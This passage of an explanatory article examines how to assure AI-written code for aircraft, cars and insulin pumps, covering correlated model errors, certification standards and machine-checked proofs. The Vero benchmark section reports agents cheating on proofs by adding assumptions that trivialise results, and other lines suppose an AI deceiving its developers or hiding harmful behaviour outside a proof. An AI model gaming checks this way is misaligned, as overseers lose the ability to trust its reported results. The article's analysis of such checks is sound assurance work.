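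Voting did cut the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, which Ron and colleagues call the strongest evidence to date that the method is useful with coding agents. However, one program caused more than half of all the failures, and the other two programs in a group can easily outvote a single bad one. Voting can't correct a mistake that two of the three share, and the worst groups still failed 419 times. None of the accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex agent failed, so a different choice of agent may sometimes avoid the common mistakes.

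Language models also share mistakes outside programming. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions and other tasks. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed with each other more, even when they came from different companies.

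In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

Multiple-choice questions may exaggerate the problem, since a tempting wrong option can mislead anyone. *When Does a Second Model Help* (2026) found that the findings of two AI reviews overlapped by 52.2% when the same model did both, and by 37% to 46% when different models did them. A second review therefore adds somewhat more new findings when a different model does it. But people relying on these reviews need to know how often both miss the same defect, and overlap in findings does not measure that.

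Suppose two checkers each miss 1% of defects. The share that both miss is 1% times the chance that the second misses a defect the first missed.

| Chance that the second checker misses what the first missed | Defects missed by both, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 1 |
| 10% | 10 |
| 50% | 50 |
| 100% (complete overlap) | 100 |

If the two checkers' misses are independent, adding the second reduces the number of missed defects by a factor of 100. If their misses overlap by 50%, it only halves the number, from 100 to 50, and if every available model overlooks those 50, a third and fourth checker will not find them either. A company could measure the overlap by planting known defects, but it would need many of them, because the first checker would miss only 100 out of 10,000. Planted defects may also be easier to find than real ones.

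### What large-scale operation can show

A large fleet in daily use, such as self-driving cars, can collect more evidence than any test programme. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, applied the 3/λ calculation to self-driving cars. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower. A hundred test cars driving non-stop at 25 miles an hour would take about 12 and a half years to cover that distance.

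By the end of June 2026, cars from Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. At that spring's pace, they would have passed 275 million about a week later. But 275 million miles is enough only if nobody dies, and a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, Waymo does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

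The evidence is already strong for injuries, which are much more common. Waymo's figures imply that its cars had about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. For crashes with any injury, the numbers are about 183 for Waymo and 1,024 for human drivers.

Waymo made this comparison itself, and it had to estimate the human figures from police reports and adjust them for where in each city its cars drive most. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* describes an outside check by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Over about 50 million miles, the institute found 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes of the kind reported to police. The second figure was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo did 4% worse than human drivers.

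Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that Waymo's cars have costly sensors while the average human drives an older car, so the comparison may partly reflect automatic emergency braking. If they are right, less of the safety gain comes from the driving software, but passengers and pedestrians still benefit from the whole car. Better equipment would also need to have a very large effect to account for all of a nearly twentyfold difference in serious crashes.

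Driving suits this approach partly because human drivers set a fairly low standard. At 25 miles an hour, their 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles works out to one death in about 3.7 million hours, a rate about 270 times the aircraft target. Less serious crashes are far more common and give an early warning. A car in trouble can usually stop, and a company can start on a few streets with a person on board. It can also compare its cars' record with that of human drivers in the same cities.

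A new airliner has few of these advantages. It cannot stop in mid-air, one failure may kill hundreds of people, and a fleet of a thousand would need about 900 years to fly three billion hours. A nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown program may go unused for years, so decades of operation yield little evidence of whether it will work in a real emergency. There are enough insulin pumps in use to accumulate many hours of operation quickly, but a wrong dose is harder to recognise than a crash, because a patient's blood sugar can go wrong for many other reasons.

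Evidence from operation also comes only after people have begun to depend on the program, and it applies only to similar conditions. Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's data come from urban roads that the company had mapped in advance. A good record can end suddenly. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that had reportedly met a target of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

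### What changes when an AI writes the code

These calculations are the same whether a person or an AI wrote the program. People have flown for decades on aircraft with software that testing had not shown to meet the billion-hour target. Requiring AI-written code to be shown to meet it through testing alone would set a standard that human-written code has never met.

AI changes the evidence available besides testing. An aircraft maker may have used similar methods and many of the same engineers for decades, while AI companies replace their leading models every few months. A new model may well be better than the old one, but the old model's record is uncertain evidence about the new one. AI writes so much code that developers can quickly learn how often a model makes ordinary mistakes, but it takes longer to learn whether it makes a fatal one every hundred million hours.

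Tests may also become less independent of the code. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) describes earlier research in which AI-written tests tended to record what a program did instead of what it should have done. When the AI worked from faulty code, the share of faults its tests caught fell from 25% to about 14%. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) found that giving the AI a written description of the intended behaviour helped, but not enough to make its tests reliable. A company can reduce the problem by having a different model write the tests from the specification, without seeing the code. However, both models may make the same mistake if the specification is easy to misread, as it was for the missile program.

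If rival manufacturers use the same model, a single misunderstanding could also end up in all their products. But AI makes it much cheaper to write several versions of a program, build simulators and search for failures. Ron and colleagues, for example, produced 69 attempts without recruiting any programmers.

The ease of changing software may be the larger difficulty, because each change weakens the evidence from earlier use. Suppose an agent revises a brake controller every week, and 100,000 cars each drive for an hour a day. Each version gets 700,000 hours on the road. Even with no failures, that supports only the claim that the controller fails at most about once in 230,000 hours.

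## What do safety standards require of code written by AI?

Because no feasible test can show that flight software meets its safety target, aviation authorities also want evidence of how a company specified, built and checked it. DO-178C sets out what that evidence should cover. RTCA, an American standards body, and its European counterpart EUROCAE completed the document in 2011, before coding agents existed, so it has no special rules for them. A supplier has to meet the same objectives whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

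A company may also propose an alternative to DO-178C. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) describes the standard as one acceptable way to comply with European rules. An alternative must provide equivalent safety and win the agency's approval. Companies that follow DO-178C can still choose their working methods. NASA researchers Holloway and Graydon (2018), who reconstructed the reasoning behind the standard in *Explicate '78*, point out that DO-178C's objectives are binding but the activities it describes for meeting them are only suggestions.

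A separate safety assessment gives each program a level from A to E, according to the worst effect its failure could have on the aircraft. The examples below come from *Explaining DO-178C*, a 2026 article in Aerospace Testing International by Andrew Longhurst, who runs a company supplying safety-critical software.

| Level | Worst effect of failure | Example | Objectives | Objectives needing an independent check |
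|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Flight controls | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | Brakes | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | Flight management | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | Maintenance data recorder | 26 | 2 |
| E | None | In-flight entertainment | 0 | 0 |

DO-178C leaves the most room for autonomy in software whose failure would do the least harm. An AI could write an entertainment system today without producing any DO-178C evidence. At Level D, the company has to show that the finished program meets its main requirements, but it doesn't have to check the source code line by line.

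### One requirement from start to finish

Suppose a flight-control program must use the backup airspeed sensor if the main sensor has given no valid reading for 200 milliseconds in flight, or if it has failed its self-test. This is a high-level requirement, which describes what the software must do but not how. Engineers refine it into low-level requirements, which are detailed enough to write code from directly. For example, a low-level requirement might be that the program must, every ten milliseconds, compare the current time with the time of the last valid reading.

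An AI then writes perhaps 20 lines of code. At Level A, engineers must be able to trace the high-level requirement to the low-level ones, to the lines of code that implement them, and to the tests and their results. They must also be able to trace each line of code back to a requirement. If a line has no requirement, either a requirement is missing or the line shouldn't be there.

Under DO-178C, someone other than the author must check that the code meets the low-level requirements. An engineer who prompts the AI and accepts its code would most naturally count as the author, so a colleague should do the check. The standard also allows a tool to do the independent reviewer's work, but a second AI model used this way would need to be qualified as a tool, and it might make the same errors as the first.

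The company writes tests from the requirements and measures how much of the code they run, which engineers call structural coverage. At Level C, the tests must run every statement. At Level B, they must also make every decision in the code evaluate to both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage, which means the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. Four tests are enough for the sensor example.

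| No reading for 200 ms | In flight | Self-test failed | Use the backup? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The tests in the top two rows differ only in whether the readings have stopped, so they show that this condition matters. They would be enough for Level B. But if the AI had misplaced a bracket, so that a failed self-test counted only after 200 milliseconds without a reading, those two tests would still pass and the bottom one would fail.

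Longhurst writes that at Level A this checking often costs more than writing the code. If so, even free code would save less than half of the combined cost, and automating the checks would save more.

### Choices that nobody specified

The sensor requirement doesn't say when the software should go back to the main sensor. The AI might write a program that switches back after one good reading, waits for 50 good readings in a row, or stays on the backup for the rest of the flight. All three programs would meet the requirement.

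The choice could still affect safety. If ice makes the main sensor cut in and out, a program that switches back after one good reading may jump between two different airspeeds several times a second. One that never switches back could leave the aircraft relying on a backup that later fails. The right choice depends on how the autopilot reacts to sudden changes and how reliable the backup is. An AI given only the requirement has no information about either.

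DO-178C calls this kind of requirement "derived", meaning that it specifies behaviour the higher-level requirements did not call for. AFuzion's *DO-178C Software Requirements for Avionics Engineers and Managers* explains that derived requirements need additional safety review because they may have no parent requirement to trace to. The developers have to write down, for example, that the software waits for 50 good readings, and send this to the people assessing the safety of the whole aircraft.

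DO-178C depends on this step. Holloway and Graydon note that the standard mostly addresses whether software is correct, meaning that it meets its requirements, and that correct software is not necessarily safe. The standard can treat correctness as enough only because all the requirements, including the derived ones, go to a separate safety process. If nobody notices a choice the AI made, the code can pass every check without any safety engineer having considered its behaviour.

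Coverage measurement will reveal some of these choices. If the AI adds a counter for the 50 good readings, the code will have a branch that no requirement mentions. Tests written from the requirements will probably miss that branch, and engineers will have to find out why it is there. But if the AI switches back after one good reading, it may need no extra code, because the same decision has the opposite outcome. Coverage can then be complete even though nobody has considered the choice.

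Human programmers leave gaps like this too. A company could reduce the risk by telling the AI to list everything the requirements left open, but models are still poor at showing where they are unsure, so the list might be incomplete. Engineers can also close common gaps in advance. EASA recommends that requirements specify how the software should handle foreseeable errors, including timers that pass their maximum and restart from zero. A 32-bit timer counting milliseconds does this after 49.7 days, longer than most tests run.

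AI can also make the gap harder to see. Charrier (2026), in *AI-based Tooling*, says that AI can usefully write requirements for existing code. If an AI did this for the sensor code, it might write a requirement to switch back after one good reading and trace it to the exact line that does so. Unless somebody labels the requirement as derived, behavior that nobody chose will look like an engineer's decision.

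### Checking the code or qualifying the tool

A company that wants to use AI-written code can verify all of it, as in the sensor example. It doesn't need to trust the AI, because all the evidence concerns the requirements, the code and the tests. Nobody certifies that a human programmer makes no mistakes either. Aviation companies already take a similar approach to compilers, the programs that translate source code into instructions for a processor. They usually test the translated program thoroughly instead of proving that the compiler is trustworthy.

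Alternatively, the company can qualify the AI as a tool and drop some of the checks. Under DO-178C, qualification must give at least as much confidence as the work the tool eliminates, reduces or automates. A companion standard, DO-330, sets out the evidence required at each of five qualification levels, from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. The level depends on what the tool does and how critical the software is.

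| What the AI does without a full separate check | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes code that goes into the aircraft | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Does one check, and its result lets the company drop other work too | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Does one check and replaces only that check | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

For TQL-5, a company mainly has to define what the tool must do, install it correctly, show that its output meets that definition, and track which version it uses. Nobody has to examine how the tool works internally. From TQL-4 upwards, DO-330 requires more detailed requirements and tests that cover them, and from TQL-3 it also requires evidence about the tool's source code. At TQL-1, the strictest level, the evidence resembles what DO-178C requires for flight software.

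A language model cannot meet those upper levels as they stand. Its behaviour comes mostly from billions of numbers set during training, and no engineer can trace any of them to a requirement. Charrier, an engineer at the software company Wind River, raises the broader problem that AI gives probabilistic answers while qualification calls for predictable ones. He also asks how the AI was trained, and whether anyone can estimate how often it will miss a real problem or report a false one.

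Randomness is easier to fix than unpredictability. A company can run a fixed copy of a model with settings that make it give the same answer to the same input every time. But slightly rewording a requirement may still change the code the model writes. Testing many inputs would help, but showing that a model misses fewer than one in 1,000 defects of a given kind would take about 3,000 realistic examples without a miss, by the same arithmetic as for failure-free hours.

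EASA expects a company to analyse the effect of any change to a qualified tool or its operating environment. If the company uses the tool for checking, it must also verify or qualify the tool again. This would be burdensome with a hosted model that its developer replaces every few months. A model whose weights the company can download and keep would be easier to manage, but the company would miss out on improvements.

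The table implies that AI should be accepted more easily as a checker of code than as its author. That makes sense if people and other tools also look for the same defects, because they may catch what the AI misses. It is less reassuring if the AI also wrote the code. A company might do better to have the AI write an ordinary program that makes one narrow check, such as whether a timer can run past its maximum. Engineers could read, test and qualify that program without having to qualify the AI that wrote it.

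DO-178C does not allow full autonomy with today's general models at Levels A and B. The models can write all the code, but people or qualified tools must still check it.

### Cars and medical devices

ISO 26262, the main standard for safety-related electronics in cars, also sets stricter requirements for higher risks, but it assesses risk differently. According to Jama Software's *What Is DO-178C?*, aviation levels depend on how severe a failure would be, while the car standard also considers how often drivers are in the relevant situation and whether they could control the car. At its strictest level, D (equivalent to aviation's A), ISO 26262 highly recommends modified condition/decision coverage, but a carmaker can justify another method.

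The approach to tools in ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, is better suited to AI. A carmaker assesses whether a tool could introduce or miss an error, and how likely the rest of the process is to prevent or catch that error. If that is very likely, the tool needs no qualification. A language model that writes brake software could therefore be acceptable if the later checks are strong enough. The carmaker would need evidence that those checks catch the kinds of mistakes the model makes, not just the kinds people make.

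IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, has three safety classes. The strictest, Class C, is for software that could contribute to death or serious injury. When assigning a class, a manufacturer must assume that the software will fail, since nobody can estimate the probability well. The standard sets no target for structural coverage and has no tool qualification levels like DO-330's. The software for an insulin pump would still need documented requirements, a detailed design, tests and risk controls, but the manufacturer has more freedom to decide how much testing is enough.

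### What regulators have proposed

Most recent regulatory work on AI concerns models that run inside products. EASA's first proposal for AI rules in aviation covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. The proposal deals with machine learning from data and leaves generative AI for later. In medicine, the US Food and Drug Administration's January 2025 draft guidance also covered devices that contain AI.

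An AI model inside an aircraft raises problems that AI-written code largely avoids. In a presentation on a planned standard for machine learning in aviation, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) explained that current certification assumes a design "done by humans for humans", with source code that engineers can trace to requirements. People cannot directly understand a complex machine-learning model or trace its inner workings to its requirements the way they can with the sensor program.

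Authorities have started to consider AI tools separately. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists trustworthy AI tools as a separate strand from the agency's rules on AI trustworthiness, in a phase of work that runs until 2027. The most direct proposal may be ISO 22440, a draft standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, according to *AI-based Tooling* (2026) by ELISA, a project that promotes the use of Linux in safety-critical systems. If ISO adopts the standard, companies would have a recognised starting point for arguing that an AI can replace a check.

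The consultancy JDA Solutions argues in *BWB and AI* (2026) that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has no rule or circular for judging an aircraft design produced with AI. It expects the FAA to treat AI output as design data that must meet existing requirements, not as a substitute for engineering judgment. This is a consultancy's opinion about designing whole aircraft, but applying the same approach to software would mean verifying all the code.

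The FAA and NASA are also considering a more flexible alternative for software that existing standards do not fit. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) tried it for the FAA on a hypothetical system that uses neural networks to steer an aircraft along the runway after landing, in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*. A company would have to show that a product has three "overarching properties": its specification captures what people need, the product does what the specification says, and anything else it contains does no unacceptable harm. The work concerns AI inside aircraft and is not FAA policy, but the third property would also apply to a choice that a coding agent made without being asked.

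Outsiders would struggle to tell whether certified aircraft already contain AI-written code. Companies describe their development methods to the certification authority in plans and records they seldom publish, and the finished code doesn't necessarily show who wrote it. A lack of public examples would therefore be weak evidence that no certified aircraft contains AI-written code.

### AI in safety engineering

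Companies also want AI to help with the documents that certification demands. In *Culture Clashes*, a paper for the engineering society SAE International, Thomas and Wagner (2026) examined how language models could be used throughout the engineering of safety-critical systems. They classified each use by how autonomous the model is, how much effect its output has, and how easily people can observe that output. They concluded that language models can be very useful as support tools but are a significant source of risk without safeguards. They also warned against relying on the models too much and against rejecting them without good reason.

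One useful way to compare tasks is by how visible an AI's mistakes would be to reviewers. Writing the sensor code may be a safer job for an AI than listing the ways the sensor could fail, even though only the code goes into the aircraft. Reviewers can examine the 20 lines of code, but if the AI leaves a failure off the list, nothing on the page shows that it is missing.

Researchers have mostly tested AI on assurance cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. An assurance case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents, according to *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025). Yu and colleagues had four models review assurance cases from healthcare, cars and computing. The models gave useful help, and DeepSeek-R1 did best, but they sometimes invented problems or made comments too general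 to act on. Yu and colleagues concluded that people still had to refine the reviews.

NASA's Graydon and Lehman were more sceptical in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025). They studied the subject partly because an FAA roadmap had suggested that AI could generate certification documents automatically. They found 14 works on using language models for assurance arguments, but only eight described a test of whether the idea worked. Some of these tests covered notation explained in online manuals. Others involved reproducing published examples, which may have been in the models' training data.

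In one test, a model looked for objections to 58 statements in a safety argument about the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, and fully matched more than half of the objections people had listed. Graydon and Lehman thought little could be concluded from this about real certification, because the published examples were small and left out much of what an aircraft needs. They also searched Google for safety cases for PES, probably meaning programmable electronic systems, and got an AI summary that included off-topic advice about masks and gloves.

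Models have improved so much since then that these failures are poor evidence of what AI can do now, but two of Graydon and Lehman's objections are still relevant. They argue that most of the effort in a safety argument goes into the thinking, so automating the writing may save little. They also point out that supervising an AI is a different task from writing the argument oneself, and that nobody knows how well people do it. An engineer reading a fluent draft may miss a hazard that she might have discovered while struggling to explain why the system is safe.

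### Do the rules protect people or preserve old methods?

The best evidence for keeping the rules is aviation's safety record. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) reports that no commercial crash on record has been attributed to a failure of software certified under DO-178. That claim excludes crashes in which the software met its requirements but the requirements were wrong. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, the software's design allowed it to push the nose down repeatedly because of false readings from a single sensor, so even perfect code from a person or an AI would not have prevented them.

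It is also unclear how much of this record is due to the standard, because aviation has experienced engineers, backup systems, trained pilots and thorough accident investigations as well. In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, Graydon and Holloway write that little is known about whether standards for safety-critical software work, or even what it would mean for them to work. Nobody has built the same aircraft software with and without DO-178C and compared the results.

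Critics who think the rules preserve old methods can draw on Holloway and Graydon's reconstruction. For many objectives, Holloway and Graydon could find no stated reason why meeting the objective was enough. The experts who wrote DO-178C broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were needed, but often disagreed about why, and disagreed even more about which levels each should apply to. This makes old methods hard to replace, because a company cannot easily show that an AI does a review's job equally well if nobody can say what the review is meant to achieve.

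Companies could instead argue directly that their software is safe, in a document called an assurance case. John Rushby of SRI, a research institute in California, has suggested that assurance cases could in principle adapt to new techniques faster than fixed guidelines do. But they also give a company more freedom to build a persuasive argument around weak evidence, and an AI that writes fluently could make such arguments easier to produce.

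The case for caution is strong when a company wants to drop one of DO-178's checks. The standard's record comes overwhelmingly from code that people wrote, and its checks developed around human mistakes. They may catch an AI's mistakes just as well, but nobody has shown this, and they could miss errors that arise when an AI fills gaps in requirements with plausible choices. The case for caution is much weaker when the company keeps every check and only changes who writes the code. A regulator who rejected that code because an AI wrote it would be asking for more than DO-178C requires.

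Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, expects the burden of proof to reverse, so that engineers who now have to justify using AI may in future have to justify not using it. That would be reasonable once AI has matched or beaten people at the same checks on real projects. Certification does not currently provide this comparison, because a company has to show that an engineer carried out a review, but not how many defects the engineer missed.

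## Can mathematical proof replace trust in the AI that wrote the code?

A company that cannot qualify a language model as a tool may still be able to use the model's code without trusting the model. In formal verification, a machine-checked mathematical proof shows that a program meets its specification, a precise statement of what the software must and must not do. The proof covers every possible input, including those nobody has tested. The Riemann hypothesis proof went through the same kind of checking.

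### A small program and its proof

Suppose an insulin pump has a dose limiter, a small program that stops the pump from delivering more than a set amount in 24 hours. It receives three numbers, in hundredths of a unit of insulin: the `limit`, the amount `given` in the past 24 hours, and the dose `requested` by the pump's main program. An AI writes this code:

```
room = limit - given
if requested <= room:
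    dose = requested
else:
    dose = room
```

The specification assumes that `given` is never above `limit`. It has three rules.

| Rule | Statement |
|---|---|
| Limit | `given + dose` is at most `limit` |
| Excess | `dose` is at most `requested` |
| Withholding | `dose` equals `requested`, or `given + dose` equals `limit` |

The withholding rule excludes a program that always returns zero, which would satisfy the limit and excess rules but leave the patient without insulin. Under all three rules, each input has only one correct dose.

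The proof has two cases. If the requested dose fits in the remaining room, the program delivers all of it, and the total stays within the limit. If it doesn't fit, the program delivers exactly the remaining room, which is less than the request and brings the total up to the limit. Every input falls into one of these cases, so the rules always hold. If the pump stores each number in 16 bits, there are about 281 trillion possible inputs, and testing them all at a million a second would take nearly nine years.

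For a computer to check this argument, someone has to write the program, the rules and the proof in a language such as Lean. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from earlier ones. If the AI had swapped the two doses in the code, the pump would deliver too much whenever the request was small. The excess rule would then be false, so no valid proof would exist and the kernel would reject any attempted proof.

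If the kernel accepts the proof, these three rules therefore hold even if the AI guessed or tried to deceive the company. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) points out that, as in mathematics, a model that is often wrong can still be useful because the checker rejects its bad proofs.

The kernel can have faults too. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that Lean has had bugs, but that programmers have written its kernel in several languages and different versions are unlikely to share a bug. A more important limit is that the guarantee covers only what someone has proved. If the AI also made the pump send the patient's records to a stranger, the proof of the three dosing rules would still be valid.

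### From person-years to weeks

Until recently, formal verification took too much work for most software. The best-known example of verified software is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, reports that the kernel had 8,700 lines of C code and that the proof took 200,000 lines. Design, documentation, programming and proof together took about 25 person-years.

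The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, puts the proof alone at 20 person-years, or half a person-day per line of code. At that rate, proving a 10,000-line pump program would take about 5,000 person-days, or more than 20 person-years.

CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the translated program behaves like the original. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* says it took six years. The article probably means person-years, since it also gives seL4's person-years as years. The effort seems to have been worthwhile. The seL4 project's website quotes researchers who spent about six years of processor time trying to make CompCert translate a program wrongly. As of early 2011, CompCert was the only compiler they had tested in which they found no such errors.

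Kleppmann argued that most companies avoid formal verification because bugs cost them less than proofs would. He expected AI to reverse this by making proofs much cheaper, while the large volume of AI-written code made them more necessary. Developers could then stop reading the code, just as they don't read the machine code a compiler produces.

The labor of writing proofs has since fallen about as sharply as Kleppmann expected. *SafeJIT* (Ebner 2026) describes a small JavaScript engine, the kind of program that runs the code in web pages. Such engines are hard to secure because they write new machine code as they run, from input an attacker may have chosen. AI agents wrote the engine in about 6,500 lines of C, along with 485,000 lines of Lean proving that its finished executables never crash on any input. This took four weeks and one researcher, who wrote no proofs. The researcher gave the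 agents about 180 prompts, 68 of which just praised their work and asked them to continue.

The researcher's expertise still mattered. On the fifth day, the researcher noticed that the agents were not using separation logic, a standard way to reason about one part of memory without considering the rest. Fixing this required changing about 28,000 lines of proof.

SafeJIT is not a fair comparison with seL4, because SafeJIT's proof doesn't establish that the engine computes the right answers. A closer match is the kernel of xv6, a small operating system, whose proof does cover correct behaviour. Kaashoek and Zeldovich verified it in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), with AI agents doing most of the proof work. According to Ebner, the proof took 102 days, including developing the method, and revealed 11 bugs.

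Google DeepMind applied the approach to libsignal, the widely used library that encrypts messages in the Signal app. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved security properties of the library, using agents that wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that the work took four weeks and that human experts reviewed every specification. The researchers also put two old bugs back into a copy of the code, and both times the system proved that the altered version was insecure.

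### How often models succeed

Benchmarks also measure how often attempts fail. The early ones mostly used short programs in Dafny, Verus or Lean. In Dafny, an automatic solver finds much of the proof and the author supplies hints. Verus brings a similar approach to Rust, a language for fast, low-level software. In Lean, the author usually has to write more of the proof.

*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that the best score on DafnyBench, which asks models to restore missing hints, rose from about 68% in the original study to 89% with newer models. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) found that models did much worse when they had to write both the code and the proof, especially in Verus and Lean. By May 2026, the company Logical Intelligence (2026) reported near-perfect scores for its agent Aleph on some tests. In August, *Vero*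 (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) introduced a harder test made of whole software projects.

| Benchmark | Task | Best single system | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench | Restore missing proof hints in Dafny | 89% | 2025 |
| Verina, translated into Dafny | Write code and proof | 76% | 2025 |
| Verina, translated into Verus | Write code and proof | 31% | 2025 |
| FVAPPS | Write code and proof in Lean | 38% | 2025 |
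| Verina | Verify code in Lean | 100% | 2026 |
| VeriSoftBench | Prove statements from real Lean projects | 94% | 2026 |
| Vero | Write and prove whole projects in Lean | 27 of 43 projects | 2026 |

In Vero, the agents received fixed specifications for 43 projects, including distributed systems and blockchain protocols, and had 90 minutes for each. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, proved 87.3% of the specifications but completed only 27 projects. Ye and colleagues counted a project as solved only if the agent proved every specification, because one unproved specification leaves room for a serious bug.

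The agent's failures came in clusters, often because several specifications depended on the same general fact that it never found. If it had an independent 87.3% chance of proving each one, it would finish an average project of 63 specifications about once in 5,000 attempts. A company could at least see which parts remained unproved, whereas an agent's ordinary bugs come with no such warning.

Vero probably understates what AI can do now, because Ye and colleagues did not test Opus 5.5, which wrote SafeJIT, and they allowed 90 minutes where Ebner allowed weeks. But the benchmark also shows why a company must control how agents submit their proofs. Of the specifications that the best agent failed, the grader rejected 14% for cheating. An agent can cheat, for example, by adding an assumption that makes the desired result trivial, so someone must also check which assumptions the proof uses.

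### What a proof leaves open

The dose limiter can hurt a patient without breaking any of its rules. Suppose the main program calculates that a patient needs −0.36 units because earlier insulin is still working. It should request nothing, but instead it stores the dose in hundredths of a unit, as −36, in a 16-bit format that has no negative numbers. The limiter then reads the request as 65,500. If the patient has already received 1 unit out of a daily limit of 40, the limiter delivers the remaining 39 units at once, which could be fatal for someone who needed no insulin.

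A further rule could limit how much insulin the pump delivers in an hour. This would make the accident less dangerous, but somebody has to think of the rule first. Similar gaps can arise when developers prove real software correct in only one situation. *Pre-QED* (2026) gives the example of a proof about a client that opens a resource, reads from it once and closes it. The proof would not cover a client that reads twice, so calling the whole library "verified" could give its users false confidence.

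The Signal proof has limits of this kind, which DeepMind disclosed. The proof covers a test program for one-to-one messaging, not all of libsignal, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026). Libnanews' *Signal* reports that it also took the behaviour of low-level cryptographic components as given.

Assumptions about the surrounding system can fail too. If changing the battery erases the pump's record of how much insulin it has given, `given` restarts at zero and the limiter allows another full day's dose. The limiter's proof is still valid, but `given` no longer matches the amount of insulin delivered, as the specification assumed it would.

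Even basic arithmetic depends on the machine. The AI could have written the test as `given + requested <= limit`, which is equivalent for ordinary whole numbers. But in 16-bit arithmetic, 100 plus 65,500 wraps round to 64, so the limiter would approve the full request of 655 units. A proof that assumes ordinary whole numbers would miss this error, while a proof based on an accurate model of the processor would fail and so reveal it.

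SafeJIT had two bugs of this type. After writing new machine code, the engine must ask the operating system to clear old instructions from the processor's cache. That request can fail, and the engine didn't check whether it had. The first proof succeeded anyway because its model of the machine didn't include the cache. The model also assumed that Linux would never place the program's data above a certain memory address, when in fact it might.

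These failures were correlated because the same agent wrote both the engine and the model of its environment, and was too optimistic in both. An agent based on a different AI model found the two bad assumptions within minutes. Once the agents corrected the environment model, the old proofs failed at the code that needed fixing. A second AI can therefore be useful even when its opinion is not enough to establish safety, because the kernel can check the repaired program.

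Timing needs a separate proof. In five cases in Vero, the agent replaced a hard-to-verify algorithm with a simpler, less efficient one that met the same specifications. That may be a good trade for a payroll system, but in flight-control software, a correct answer that arrives too late can be as bad as a wrong one. To prove limits on running time, engineers need an accurate model of the processor's timing.

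Some of the tools also have to be trusted. Trustworthy Systems says it did not verify seL4's assembly code or its 1,200 lines of startup code. When a proof covers only source code, a compiler can still introduce an error. The SafeJIT and Signal proofs avoid that problem by applying to machine code directly, but they depend on a correct description of the processor. One tool that Ebner used to produce such a description left out a pair of brackets, which made the modelled floating-point registers eight bits wide.

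AI can help reduce the number of tools that people have to trust. Dafny and Verus rely on large solvers, and a bug in one could let a false claim through. The agents in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) built verified programs that check solvers' answers, and used them to avoid trusting one of Verus's solvers for the code in the study. These checks also prevent an agent from passing verification by exploiting a bug in that solver. People still have to trust some kernels and compilers, a few parsers, and the specifications.

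A specification can leave out something users need. For example, a patient with an infection may need more insulin than usual. Once the limiter reaches its limit, it delivers no more, as it should, but none of its rules requires an alarm, so the patient may not find out until they are seriously ill. Cade Metz writes in *Cyber Defence* that designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong once people start using a program. For some products, people may not even agree on what correct behaviour would be. *AI writes buggy code. A Silicon Valley startup wants to fix it*, in The Indian Express, gives social media services as an example.

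### Is the specification easier to trust than the code?

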